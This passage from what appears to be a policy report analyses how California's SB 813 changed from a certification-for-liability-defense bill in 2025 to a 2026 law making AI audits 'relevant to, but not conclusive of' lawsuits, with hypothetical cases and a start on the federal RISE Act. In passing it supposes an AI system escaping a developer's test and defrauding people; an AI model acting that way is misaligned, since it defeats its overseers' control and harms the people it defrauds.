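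Outsiders can check parts of a signatory's conduct. A researcher who can't find published evaluator criteria from a company with a qualifying model has good grounds to ask the AI Office about it, as does one who meets the criteria and gets no access. Claims to an exemption are harder to trace, because the justification goes into the Model Report and the public summary needs only a high-level account of the results and safeguards. A company can skip outside testing on the ground that a model is similarly safe, satisfy the AI Office and never mention the exemption publicly.

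Seven developers are too few for statistical analysis, and they differ in many ways besides their response to the code. Meta published the weights of many of its models, so outsiders could test those models after release without an invitation. The Chinese companies answer to other regulators and may care less about the European market. Time alone is also a poor measure of access.

A fairer test would follow the same developers over time and compare changes at signatories with those at companies that did not sign. It would require data on how many evaluators tested for each risk, how many days they had, which model versions they saw and how free they were to publish. The AI Office already receives most of this data in the Model Reports. It could publish yearly figures without naming companies or disclosing findings about any model.

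## California's SB 813 in 2025: certification in exchange for a liability defense

The EU code gives signatories credit with a regulator but does not affect injured people's claims. California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney presented it in March 2025, would have let a developer get an AI model certified by a private organization and use the certificate to defeat a lawsuit if the model later hurt someone. California enacted a law under the same number in September 2026, which LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, but it offers developers far less.

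McNerney had filed SB 813 in February as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. On March 26 he replaced the whole text with a plan for "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs), private bodies that would set AI safety standards and certify models that met them.

### From application to courtroom

Under the March text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025), certification would have worked like this:

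1. A private organization applies to the state attorney general to become an MRO and submits a plan. The plan explains how it will audit models and deal with high-impact risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, malign persuasion and models that escape the developer's control. It also specifies when an updated model needs a new certificate.
2. The attorney general decides whether the plan "ensures acceptable mitigation of risk", taking into account the applicant's staff, the rigor of its methods and its independence from the AI industry. The attorney general can't modify the plan, and must designate at least one MRO.
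3. The designation lasts three years, after which the MRO can reapply. The attorney general can revoke it earlier if the plan is materially misleading, the MRO systematically departs from it, the MRO loses its independence, its methods become obsolete, or a model it certified causes significant harm.
4. The MRO audits a developer that wants a certificate, and certifies that it has used "heightened care" and followed best practices for preventing injury and property damage. The MRO must decertify a model that no longer meets its requirements.
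5. The model injures someone or damages property, and the victim sues. If a certificate covered the model at the time of the injury, the defendant has an affirmative defense against everything except claims of intentional misconduct.

Because only the date of the injury mattered, a developer could release a model first, get it certified afterwards, and be protected against claims for later injuries. If the MRO withdrew the certificate, people injured afterwards could sue as usual, but the defense would still defeat claims for injuries that occurred while the model was certified, even if the MRO had known about the problem for months. Withdrawal would immediately expose the developer to lawsuits over new injuries, so an MRO that wanted to keep its client had a reason to delay.

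Developers could use the defense, and so could companies that bought a certified model and built it into their own products. The only exception was for intentional misconduct, so the defense covered negligence, gross negligence and recklessness.

### What developers would have had to disclose

Each MRO's plan had to include a way to ensure that developers reported detected risks, incidents, and their efforts to reduce risks. All of this information comes from the developer's own files. The bill set no minimum for access to the model itself, such as a number of days for testing or a version without safeguards. If one MRO had spent a month attacking a model and another had only read reports and interviewed staff, their certificates would have had the same effect in court.

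The bill made outside testing optional. It defined "security vendors" as third parties that an MRO or a developer engages to evaluate a model, including by red teaming. An applicant had to describe how it intended to use vendors, "if any". The attorney general might have rejected a plan without outside testing as insufficiently rigorous, but couldn't have added the testing itself.

The bill would have given independent researchers no access to models and no protection against lawsuits or account closures. It would have required an MRO's plan to cover protections for whistleblowers at certified developers, and required the MRO to check each year whether civil society representatives took part in its evaluations and reports. Neither requirement would have helped a university laboratory test a model.

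SB 813 would have given the public slightly more information. Each MRO would have had to send the legislature and the attorney general a yearly report on its certifications, with aggregate assessment results, and keep its documents for ten years. *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, from the office of State Senator Jerry McNerney, described the MROs as nonprofits with public standards, but the March text did not require them to be nonprofits or to make their standards public.

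### The case for the bargain

Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, promoted SB 813 as its sponsor. Its cofounder Andrew Freedman called the bill a "win-win" that would give developers a competitive advantage while ensuring responsible development. A group of academics and civil society experts wrote in support, arguing that traditional agencies can't easily regulate AI because its abilities are too hard to forecast, and that independent experts could set strong standards while still answering to elected leaders. Gillian Hadfield, whose idea of regulatory markets the bill resembled, also praised it.

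Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, made the most detailed argument for rewarding developers with legal protection, though he wrote that the views were his own. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that lawsuits are America's default way of governing AI developers, and a poor one. Most injury cases end in a dismissal or a settlement, so few produce a ruling that other companies can follow. Courts award very different sums for similar harms. Only about half the money reaches victims, and the rest goes to lawyers and other costs.

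Ball thinks lawsuits work worst when a user misuses a model to harm somebody else. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he expects AI to become as basic to the economy as telephone lines. Liability also depends on whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Ball argues that because people use intelligence for everything, it is hard to say which harms a company selling human-level intelligence could not have foreseen.

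Claimants also tend to pursue whoever has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, an agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus and injured someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however small its part. He worries that a single bad ruling could set American AI back by much more than a month during a race with China.

Ball does not trust a central regulator to do better either. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies would lobby it to slow AI down, and Congress might underfund it. He says the federal bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has never received the funding it needs, although both parties have often supported the controls. Philanthropists and companies could fund private bodies sooner.

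The telephone comparison has weaknesses. Ball notes that many of the industries with this kind of protection are among the most heavily regulated in the United States, whereas SB 813's standards were optional. A phone line carries whatever the caller says, but a language model may write the fraudulent message itself. And a company that took reasonable care isn't negligent, even if it could foresee the harm. Ball's better point is that a developer finds out what a jury considers reasonable only after someone has been hurt.

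Ball also compares lawsuits with the federal vaccine injury program, which delivers about 85% of its money to victims. But that program pays people who would otherwise have had to sue. Under Ball's plan, which has no such fund, the victim of a cyberattack could pursue only the attacker, who may be impossible to find.

Ball's liability shield is much narrower than the March bill's. It covers only harm that other people cause by misusing a model, so a developer would still be liable if its own system escaped from a test and began defrauding people. A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose the protection. The plan excludes self-driving cars, robots and drones because Ball thinks existing law suits them reasonably well. A commission with technical members would license the certifiers, which would audit every developer once a year.

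Ball relies on collective punishment to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier. If the commission revokes a negligent certifier's license, all its clients lose their liability protection, including those that did nothing wrong. A prudent company should therefore avoid a certifier known to be lax.

Whether this works depends on how likely revocation is. In the earlier invented example, an affirmative defense saved a developer $9 million a year, and a shallow check cost $2.7 million less than deep access. If the developer lost one year of protection after a revocation, choosing the lenient certifier would still save it money unless that certifier's chance of losing its designation was above 30% a year ($2.7 million ÷ $9 million). If finding a new certifier took two years, the threshold would be 15%. A commission that seldom noticed bad audits would revoke designations far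 less often than either threshold. The March bill might not have had even this deterrent, since it didn't say whether certificates would survive the revocation of an MRO's designation.

### The Judiciary Committee's critique

The Senate Judiciary Committee took up the bill on April 29. Its staff analysis, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), called independent expert evaluation a strong policy aim but objected to what it described as near total immunity. It suggested that the trust of consumers, businesses and government buyers could be enough of a reward for getting certified.

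The analysis describes a hypothetical developer that gets a certificate for self-driving software and sells the software to a company with a fleet of cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family can't hold either company liable, because proving intentional misconduct is "an extremely high bar". The MRO may lose its designation, but that wouldn't help the family.

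In a second example, a certified companion chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide. The certificate would block the family's claim, even though another pending bill, SB 243, would have created a right to sue.

Ball's narrower plan would avoid both outcomes, because it excludes self-driving cars and because a chatbot that urges its own user toward suicide is hardly customer misuse. The examples are therefore stronger objections to how SB 813 was drafted than to certification itself, though they were accurate about the bill before the committee.

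The committee also considered how certification would affect companies' incentives. Ordinary negligence law gives a company a financial reason to keep looking for dangers. A certified developer would have had little reason to do more than its MRO required. A company using the model would have had a reason to look less, because only intent could defeat the defense, and intent would be hard to show if the company didn't know about the danger. The committee called this a "check-the-box" approach and thought SB 813 set a ceiling for AI safety, whereas SB 1047 would have set a floor.

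Supporters could answer that certification was meant to continue after release. MRO plans had to cover post-deployment practices, incident reports and noncompliance, so a strict MRO could have demanded constant monitoring and withdrawn the certificate of a developer that neglected it. But the bill didn't require MROs to be strict. The earlier arithmetic also supports the committee's view, since an unconditional defense removed most of what a developer would gain from repairs.

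The committee expected MROs to lower their standards to attract clients, and saw little in the bill to stop them. The bill set no threshold for independence from the industry. Each MRO would audit its own board and funding and report the results to the attorney general, who might not have the staff to check them. Revocation was the only penalty, however serious the violation. Gujarat's experience suggests the worry was reasonable. The bill also gave developers no extra reward for choosing a more demanding MRO, which weakens the argument supporters could make that MROs would have competed on cost and better methods.

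Fathom's own position made this worse. It told the committee that probably only a handful of organizations had the expertise to become MROs, and that it was one of them. Fathom was asking for a law that would give its own certificates legal value. That interest doesn't refute its arguments, and an organization that believes in a scheme may sensibly want to help run it. But with so few candidates, MROs might have faced little competition, and an attorney general who had to designate at least one would have found it hard to reject a weak applicant.

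### Trial lawyers, civil society and industry

Only Fathom and 21 individuals were on record in support. The opponents included groups that seldom agree with one another.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that the defense was either unnecessary or harmful. If an MRO wrote good standards, a developer could already show in court that it had followed them, and the court could treat them as a measure of reasonable care. If the standards were poor, an injured person shouldn't lose a claim because of them. The best reply is that a developer must go through much of a lawsuit before it learns how much weight the court will give that evidence, so the chance to use it may not persuade the developer to accept an audit it dislikes. Trial lawyers also earn their living from these lawsuits. Even so, their argument makes it hard to justify a defense that holds regardless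 of the audit's quality.

In *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, published in The Dispatch, AI policy researcher Anton Leicht raised a different problem with the reward. He argued that developers would seek certification only if careful companies still feared lawsuits. If legislators made liability more predictable, fewer developers would need a certificate, so supporters of private governance would have a reason to leave the law unclear. He also argued that the threat of a lawsuit years later may not deter developers who believe their next model will transform the world, and that only a government can step in before release. SB 813 neither removed nor created any such state power, and Leicht feared that lawmakers would grow complacent once private bodies were doing the work.

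A coalition of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity argued that the defense was too broad. In its example, a certified AI drone carrying a weapon accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. The developer would escape liability even if the attorney general was already moving to revoke the MRO's designation and the MRO had begun to decertify the developer. Excluding recklessness, as Ball's plan does, would deny the defense in some of these cases, but not where the developer was merely careless.

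The coalition also wanted the attorney general to be able to act against an MRO whose plan was misleading but not "materially" so, or whose failures were not systematic. This complaint is less persuasive, because regulators generally need room to overlook small errors, and certificates would be unreliable if officials could shut down an MRO over any inaccuracy. The groups preferred that the state regulate AI developers directly, like makers of other dangerous products. McNerney's supporters could point out that Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required audits, only seven months before.

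Industry groups opposed the bill too, although it offered companies more legal protection than any of the laws passed in Ohio, Colorado or Texas. The California Chamber of Commerce asked what "heightened care" and "significant harm" meant, and doubted that the attorney general's office had the technical expertise to approve MROs. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted the state to build on existing standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Both complained that the bill kept industry out of the MROs.

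The questions about definitions were fair, since a developer can't judge the value of a certificate without knowing when it might be revoked. The case for excluding industry was stronger than the case against it, because a certifier run by its clients would hardly be independent. The rules could have let companies comment on draft standards without giving them seats on the board. Ball suggested a compromise in which certifiers could hire people from AI companies, but might have to make them sell their shares, keep recent industry employees off the board, or limit the proportion of staff from industry.

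The industry's opposition is some evidence of how much developers would want in return for opening their models to outside testing. Even near immunity didn't win over the trade groups that spoke for business. But most of those groups' members don't build advanced AI models, so the groups' letters don't show what OpenAI or Anthropic would have accepted.

Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* offered qualified support from a free-market perspective, welcoming a voluntary alternative to heavy regulation but warning that private bodies tend to acquire public powers. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, for expelling a firm without adequate government review. An MRO would have had less power than FINRA, because a developer that lost its certificate could have kept selling its model.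 The warning would matter more if courts or insurers came to treat certification as necessary.

### From a defense to a presumption

McNerney agreed to amend the bill, and the committee approved it by ten votes to none. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) lists three other members as not voting.

Under the amendments, the attorney general would write minimum requirements for MRO plans and conflict-of-interest rules that required MROs to report on their board members, donors and certification income. The attorney general could also charge MROs fees to cover the cost of supervising them. The amendments clarified that MROs would certify specific models and applications instead of companies, but Ball had argued for regulating companies because developers update their models almost weekly. The value of a certificate would have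 depended on how large an update had to be before the MRO reviewed the model again.

The most important amendment replaced the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption. If an MRO had certified the model at the time of the injury, the court would presume that the developer had used due care ("reasonable care" in the next version). The claimant could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, even if that evidence wasn't strong.

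In the committee's self-driving example, the March text would have ended the family's lawsuit once the companies proved that the software had a certificate. Under the amended text, the fleet company has no protection, because the presumption covers only developers. The software developer keeps the presumption until the family produces evidence that it missed an obvious flaw, such as test records or an engineer's testimony. The case then continues much as if there were no certificate.

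The presumption would have added little to ordinary law, since a person who sues for negligence already has to prove that the defendant was careless. Anyone with enough evidence to win would almost always have had enough to overcome the presumption. The presumption might have helped a developer when the claimant had no direct evidence and asked the jury to infer carelessness from the accident itself. It wouldn't have helped against a claim of strict product liability, in which the defendant's care is irrelevant. California courts have long applied strict liability to defective goods, though how far that rule covers AI software is unsettled. The affirmative defense would have defeated strict liability claims as well.

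The amendment would also have made it riskier for developers to be candid with an MRO, which would have kept their reports of detected risks and incidents for ten years. Under the March text, a claimant could do little with these records without proof of intent, but under the amended text a single document from them might have been all the contrary evidence the claimant needed. Developers would therefore have had more reason to choose an MRO that asked few questions.

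| | Ball's plan | SB 813, March 2025 | SB 813, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses certifiers | A commission with technical members | Attorney general | Attorney general, with rules on plans and conflicts of interest |
| Who gets protection | Developers | Any defendant | Developers |
| Harm covered | Injury or damage from other people's misuse | Personal injury and property damage | Personal injury and property damage |
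| Form of protection | Safe harbor from lawsuits | Affirmative defense | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
| What defeats it | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence | Intentional misconduct | Contrary admissible evidence |

In the earlier invented example, a weak presumption was worth less to a developer than the cost of giving deep access, and the amended bill's presumption was especially easy to overcome. Ball had considered a presumption as an alternative and conceded that some companies might decline to take part if that was all they were offered. The amended bill had better safeguards against lax certifiers than the March text, but it gave developers little reason to hire a strict certifier.

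The bill then went to the California Senate Appropriations Committee, which weighs what legislation will cost the state. In its analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the committee called the attorney general's costs unknown but potentially significant. It also warned that the presumption might encourage people to bring claims they would otherwise have dropped, with each eight-hour day in court costing about $10,500. That warning is hard to follow, because a presumption in the developer's favor should discourage claims if it has any effect.

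On May 12, 2025, the committee placed SB 813 on its suspense file, a list of costly bills that it decides on together, according to AI Law Wiki's *California SB 813 AI Safety Commission 2026* (2026). The committee held the bill on May 23, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*, and it went no further that year. The committee usually doesn't explain why a bill on the file fails, so it is unclear whether cost, the breadth of the opposition or the weakened reward counted most against SB 813.

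## California's SB 813 in 2026: from a liability defense to a piece of evidence

The Senate Appropriations Committee held SB 813 in May 2025. Senator McNerney brought it back on January 5, 2026, without the presumption that a certified developer had used reasonable care. For six months the bill offered developers no help in court. Then an Assembly committee added a sentence making an AI audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, and that sentence remained in the law Governor Newsom signed on September 9.

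### Who removed the presumption

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the bill's versions, votes and official analyses, lists the January changes as the author's own amendments, so McNerney formally removed the presumption himself. The analyses don't name anyone who asked him to.

Several groups had reason to want the presumption dropped. The trial lawyers' association had fought any legal shield throughout 2025. The Appropriations Committee's analysis had listed two costs, the attorney general's work in approving certifiers and the extra court time that a presumption might cause. The January text removed the court cost by dropping the presumption. It probably also reduced the attorney general's costs by having a new commission approve certifiers, with one seat for the attorney general or a designee. The committee passed the bill 5 to 2 on January 22, and the full Senate passed it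 31 to 7 five days later. The timing suggests that cost mattered, but that is a guess.

A Senate floor analysis dated August 30, 2026 still repeats the committee's 2025 warning about the presumption, so anyone who read only that document would wrongly think the presumption was still in the bill.

### From certificates to standards

The January text kept most of the 2025 provisions under new names. MROs became independent verification organizations (IVOs), and a new eight-member state commission would approve them. Commission members could not work for AI companies, own shares in them, or take a job with an IVO within a year of leaving the commission. An organization applying to become an IVO had to define an acceptable level of risk, explain how it would measure that risk and set targets. It also needed procedures for supervising a model after certification, including after the developer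 had retrained it.

Under the January bill, IVOs could still certify models and withdraw certificates, but a certificate no longer had any effect in court. The commission was to recommend what state agencies should require of the AI they buy, so a certificate might eventually have helped a company win state contracts. Otherwise, its only benefit was to the company's reputation. The bill required more of certifiers than the 2025 bill had and gave developers less reason to hire one. TechNet complained to the Senate that the bill "lacks clear incentives".

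In June, McNerney replaced the whole design. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for the hearing on July 1, describes a seven-member commission that would write two kinds of standards:

- A minimum compliance standard would be the test of whether an AI system met the safety requirements of existing California law.
- An advanced safety standard would be the test of whether a system substantially exceeded those requirements, followed emerging best practices and achieved "demonstrable outcomes".

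Ordinary AI auditors could apply the minimum standard, while IVOs, described in the analysis as "effectively super-auditors", would specialize in the advanced one. The bill no longer included certificates.

This version of SB 813 came closest to rewarding outside testing itself. The advanced standard had to cover how a system performed in operation, how people might foreseeably misuse it, whether its safeguards were adequate and whether it needed monitoring after release. An auditor could hardly judge all that from documents, but the text gave auditors no right of access to a model. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked the upper tier because it gave developers that exceeded the minimum a credible way to prove it.

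The July 1 amendments added the sentence about lawsuits. The committee presented it as one of several responses to "stakeholder feedback" and did not name the stakeholder. The sentence covered audits under any standard the commission published, so a minimum audit and an advanced one would have had the same formal standing in court. A jury might well have been more impressed by the advanced audit, but a developer that wanted the legal benefit at the lowest price would have bought the minimum one.

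The two-tier design lasted until August 24, when McNerney's amendments dropped the commission and both tiers. By then the Assembly Appropriations Committee had estimated that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars. The state's Department of Technology had warned that its work would overlap with duties under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the 2025 law that makes large developers publish safety frameworks. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the commission's seven members could know enough to write standards for medicine, banking and cybersecurity. The amendments gave a smaller job to the existing Government Operations Agency, which sets the qualifications for auditors but has no duty to write standards for AI systems. An amendment two days later narrowed the definition of an audit.

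| Text | Who runs the program | What the outsider judges | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 5 | New eight-member commission | Whether companies used heightened care, under the IVO's own plan | None |
| June 16 | New seven-member commission | Whether a system complies with state law or meets an advanced safety standard | None; failing a standard is not enough for liability |
| July 2 | Same commission | Whether a system meets a minimum or an advanced standard | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
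| August 24 | Government Operations Agency | Whether a system meets the minimum safety requirements of state law | Same |
| August 26, signed September 9 | Government Operations Agency | Whether the company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law | Same |

### What section 8898.4 does

The liability rules are in section 8898.4 of the Government Code, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Under the first half of the section, nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before developing, selling or using an AI system in California. The state does not endorse any model. An IVO can register without carrying out compliance audits, and nobody is liable "solely" for failing to meet a standard.

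That last provision helps developers a little. In California, breaking a safety statute or regulation can lead a court to presume negligence. Without the provision, an injured person might argue that a standard the state had identified was such a rule, and that failing to meet it was negligence in itself. The word "solely" makes that argument much harder, but the injured person can still present the failure as one piece of evidence.

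The second half contains the sentence about audits, which covers any lawsuit alleging that a defendant's development, modification or use of an AI system caused harm, so it applies to businesses that use AI as well as to developers. An audit is relevant if someone performed it "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter". The wording leaves several gaps.

The act doesn't settle who has to do the audit. The provision that makes audits voluntary refers to a "covered AI audit", which the act defines, but the sentence on lawsuits refers only to "an audit". Nothing in the text limits the benefit to audits by independent verification organizations (IVOs). A company might argue that an audit by its own staff qualifies if they followed an identified standard, though a judge could reasonably reject that because the act is about outside auditors.

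The meaning of "identified" is also unclear. The July text referred to standards that the commission had published, but the enacted law has no such list. It requires the agency to "identify and consider" existing standards when it writes the criteria for IVOs, and those may include standards from AI developers. Read literally, the law could let a developer earn the credit by passing an audit against a standard the developer had helped to write.

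The July text required the auditor to have performed the audit "on the system or model". The August 24 amendments deleted those words, possibly because an audit of internal controls examines a company more than a model. Without them, a defendant may be able to offer an audit that did not cover the system that caused the damage, and the audit's age and scope affect only how much weight it deserves.

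The sentence also covers the fact that an audit took place, whether or not the company passed, so a claimant could use a bad audit just as a defendant could use a good one.

None of this will matter for some time, because the agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish its application requirements and criteria. The act sets no deadline for designating the first IVO and, unlike the January text, doesn't require the state to designate any.

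### What a court could already hear

California courts could already consider an AI audit without SB 813, because the state's Evidence Code admits all relevant evidence unless a statute excludes it. In a negligence case, bringing in outside auditors is some evidence that a company was careful. Judges also tell juries that they may consider what is customary in an industry, though custom doesn't decide what was reasonable. SB 813's phrase "relevant to, but not conclusive of" comes close to summarizing that practice.

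The new law might still make a small difference, because a judge can no longer exclude a qualifying audit as irrelevant. But the Evidence Code also lets a judge exclude relevant evidence that would mislead the jury or waste too much time, and SB 813 doesn't appear to remove that power. A judge could well use it to exclude an old audit of another product.

The sentence also covers only the fact of the audit. The auditor's report is hearsay, a statement made outside court, and the ordinary hearsay rules still apply. To put the report's conclusions before a jury, the developer might have to call the auditor as a witness, and the claimant's lawyer could then ask what the auditor did not examine. A developer that relies on an audit would also find it hard to avoid handing over the whole report.

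The biggest change could come in strict liability cases, where evidence of the company's care often has little relevance. Because SB 813 covers every action over harm from AI, a developer could argue that its audit is now relevant in these cases too. A court might respond that the legislature didn't intend to change product liability law through one sentence in a bill about auditors. Until a court rules on the question, strict liability is the only area where the provision might give developers something they didn't already have.

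The sentence's main value may be that it prevents developers from arguing that passing an audit settles the question of care, and claimants from arguing that the audit is irrelevant. That gives a developer's lawyers slightly more certainty, but much less than the defense McNerney first proposed would have.

### One lawsuit under three texts

A hypothetical case shows how far the reward shrank. A developer sells a software agent that sorts and files business documents. In February, an outside organization audits the developer and gives it a clean result, including a certificate for the agent if the law provides for one. In May, the developer updates the agent so that it can delete duplicate files without asking. In August, the agent deletes six years of a customer's records and their backups, which cost $2 million to rebuild. The customer sues the developer for negligence. The example assumes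 that the court treats the lost records as damaged property.

The customer's evidence would be strong if it included a message in which an engineer warned, before the May release, that nobody had tested the delete function, and weak if it proved only that the agent deleted the records.

Under the March 2025 text, the developer has to prove that a certificate covered the agent in August. If it does, the customer has to prove intentional misconduct. The engineer's warning suggests carelessness and perhaps recklessness, but nobody at the company meant to destroy the records. The developer wins with either version of the evidence, probably before trial.

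The customer's best argument concerns the update. Each certifier had to specify how large a change required a new certificate. If adding the delete function exceeded that threshold and the developer hadn't gone back to the certifier, the customer could argue that the agent in use in August was not the one the certifier had approved. The developer has to prove the defense, so real doubt on this point would hurt its case. If the defense failed, the case would continue as ordinary negligence. The outcome of a $2 million dispute might therefore depend on a technical threshold that the certifier wrote and the developer knew in advance.

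**Under the April 2025 amendment**, the developer again proves the certificate, and the court presumes that it used reasonable care. With the strong evidence, the customer produces the engineer's message, which is admissible evidence to the contrary, and the presumption no longer applies. The customer must still persuade the jury that a careful company would have tested the delete function, which shouldn't be difficult. With the weak evidence, the customer can offer only the accident itself against the presumption, and the developer probably wins.

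Suppose the state identified a standard before these events and the February audit followed it. Under the enacted law, the developer gets no defense and no presumption. The customer has to prove carelessness, as in any negligence case, and the developer may tell the jury about the audit. The customer's lawyer will point out that the audit took place three months before anyone added the delete function, and that the auditor looked at company procedures without running the agent. The customer probably wins with the engineer's message. Without it, the jury has to decide whether the loss alone shows carelessness, and the audit helps the developer a little.

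| | March 2025 text | April 2025 amendment | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must prove | That a certificate covered the agent | That a certificate covered the agent | Nothing; it may present the audit |
| What the customer must prove | Intentional misconduct | Carelessness, after producing evidence against the presumption | Carelessness |
| Effect of the May update | May end the certificate's protection | May end the certificate's protection | Reduces the weight of the audit |
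| Probable winner, strong evidence | Developer | Customer | Customer |
| Probable winner, weak evidence | Developer | Developer | Uncertain |

The first two columns apply only if the certificate was still valid after the update. Otherwise, the customer's position under both 2025 texts is roughly the same as under ordinary law.

The audit could even help the customer under the enacted law. If the auditor had noted with approval that the developer's own rules required tests before every release, the customer could cite the audit to show that the developer knew what a careful company does, and the engineer's message to show that it hadn't done so.

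### What counts as an audit

The act defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. Internal controls are the measures a company uses to make sure it follows its own rules, such as sign-offs, records and the separation of duties. An auditor of a large developer under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act might check whether the developer has a process for carrying out its published safety framework and whether staff follow it.

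An auditor can do that work with interviews and files. The act doesn't require the auditor to query the model, see a version without safeguards or have a minimum number of days. It doesn't require the company to give independent researchers access or protect them from lawsuits and account closures. A covered audit could therefore rank below even public queries on the access scale in this report's first section, though the auditor would see company documents that most testers never see.

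The definition was broader for two days in August. The August 24 text covered audits of whether "an AI system or model" met state law's minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security, which would often have required the auditor to examine the product. The published analyses don't explain why the August 26 text covered internal controls instead.

There is a reasonable case for auditing controls. Accountants have long done such audits, and two teams examining the same records should reach similar conclusions, which can't be said of tests for dangerous capabilities. Controls also last longer than test results. In the invented lawsuit, a test of the agent in February would have revealed nothing about a function added in May, while an auditor who asked how the developer checks its updates might have found the weakness that caused the loss. But a covered audit extends only to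 the controls that state law makes necessary. Unless some law required the developer to test its updates, the auditor would have had no reason to ask about them.

IVOs are supposed to do more. To be designated, an organization must be able to assess the risks of AI systems in operation, and its application must describe the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. Anthropic wrote in its letter of support that audits examine internal controls, while IVOs have the expertise to assess advanced models themselves. But the legal benefit attaches to "an audit". If a court reads that to mean a covered AI audit, an ordinary auditor's review of paperwork would earn full credit under the act, while a month of skilled testing by an IVO would earn none. The developer could still ask the court to consider the testing under the general rules of evidence.

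Outsiders will also find it hard to learn what IVOs do. The January text would have required each IVO to report every year on its certifications, the combined results and the repairs it had ordered. The enacted law requires an IVO to summarize its standards and methods and disclose changes in its governance, funding or application. It doesn't have to report how many companies it examined, whether it tested any models or what it found. The first report is due no sooner than a year after designation, so none will appear before 2029 if the agency uses all the time it has.

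The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had written that independent evaluation can reveal hidden risks only if auditors have the "expertise, independence, access, and standards" they need. The enacted law covers auditors' expertise and independence but leaves the standards largely to other bodies. Auditors still have to negotiate access with the company that pays for the audit.

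### Supporters and opponents

SB 813 gained supporters as it offered developers less. In 2025 Fathom was the only organization on record supporting it. By the July 1 hearing it had ten supporters, including Oakland Privacy, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body. The trial lawyers and civil society groups that had attacked the liability shield no longer appeared among the opponents. TechNet and a Los Angeles-area business association still opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce said it would oppose it unless McNerney amended it. Encode, an AI advocacy group, wanted the legislature to appoint some of the commissioners and got that change, but the commission itself lasted only until August.

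The Assembly passed the final text on August 30 by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate agreed to it the same day by 37 to 0. The Senate's analysis for that vote lists Anthropic, Encode and Fathom as supporters and only the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, as an opponent. TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce aren't listed, but that doesn't prove they had changed their minds, because the last amendments were only four days old. OpenAI doesn't appear on any list of positions that CalMatters collects for the bill.

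Anthropic called the law a "simple but important step" toward a supply of qualified evaluators, but said more work was needed to make developers accept outside assessment. In June the company had published a much more demanding plan, in which evaluators would see a developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and question its staff. Anthropic's support for SB 813 is weak evidence of how much the legal credit is worth to a developer, because the law costs the company nothing unless it chooses to hire an auditor, and it already works with outside evaluators.

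The Business Software Alliance argued that a California program for IVOs was premature, that the safeguards on their competence were too weak and that the state should rely on international standards. The act partly meets the last point by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing audit frameworks where practicable. The alliance also objected to the sentence on lawsuits, warning that undefined "identified standards" would create uncertainty in court and could turn voluntary audits into a de facto expectation. This objection is harder to answer, because a claimant's lawyer could ask a developer why it never had the kind of audit that the legislature considers relevant, and section 8898.4 doesn't forbid the question.

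If juries did hold a missing audit against developers, the law would put more pressure on them to get one than its wording suggests. In the earlier invented example, the right to present an audit cut a developer's chance of losing from 50% to 48%, which was worth $0.4 million a year. If going without one raised the chance to 52%, having an audit would be worth $0.8 million a year. That would cover the $0.3 million shallow check, but only about a quarter of the $3 million cost of deep access.

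## Other American proposals, 2025 and 2026: protection for disclosure and compulsory audits

SB 813 began as an exchange in which a developer hired an outside certifier and received a legal defense. Other American bills include either outside review or legal protection, but not both. The RISE Act in Congress and SB 3444 in Illinois would protect developers that publish documents about their models, even if no outsider has tested them. SB 315 in Illinois and a bipartisan bill in Congress take the opposite approach, requiring large developers to accept auditors and offering very little in return. Of these bills, only SB 315 has become law.

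### The RISE Act: immunity for publishing a model card

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the bill on June 12, 2025. U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) deals with AI products that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other licensed professionals use to serve clients. If such a product makes an error, its developer is immune from civil liability. To qualify, the developer must:

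- publish a model card before deployment, which describes the product's training data sources, evaluation methods, performance, limitations and safeguards
- publish a model specification, which includes the hidden instructions the product receives, any guiding document used in training, and the instructions for people who rate its answers
- give professionals clear documentation of known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses
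- update all of this within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a new and material failure

The immunity doesn't cover recklessness or willful misconduct. The bill overrides other state-law claims, except those involving fraud, knowing misrepresentation or matters outside professional use.

Today, if a radiologist's AI tool misses a tumor, the patient can sue both the radiologist and the developer. Under the RISE Act, the patient could sue only the radiologist, and would probably lose if a careful radiologist would also have trusted the tool. The patient would then recover nothing, even if the developer had tested the tool carelessly. Read literally, the Act's immunity for developers would also stop a radiologist who had paid damages from recovering part of them from the developer.

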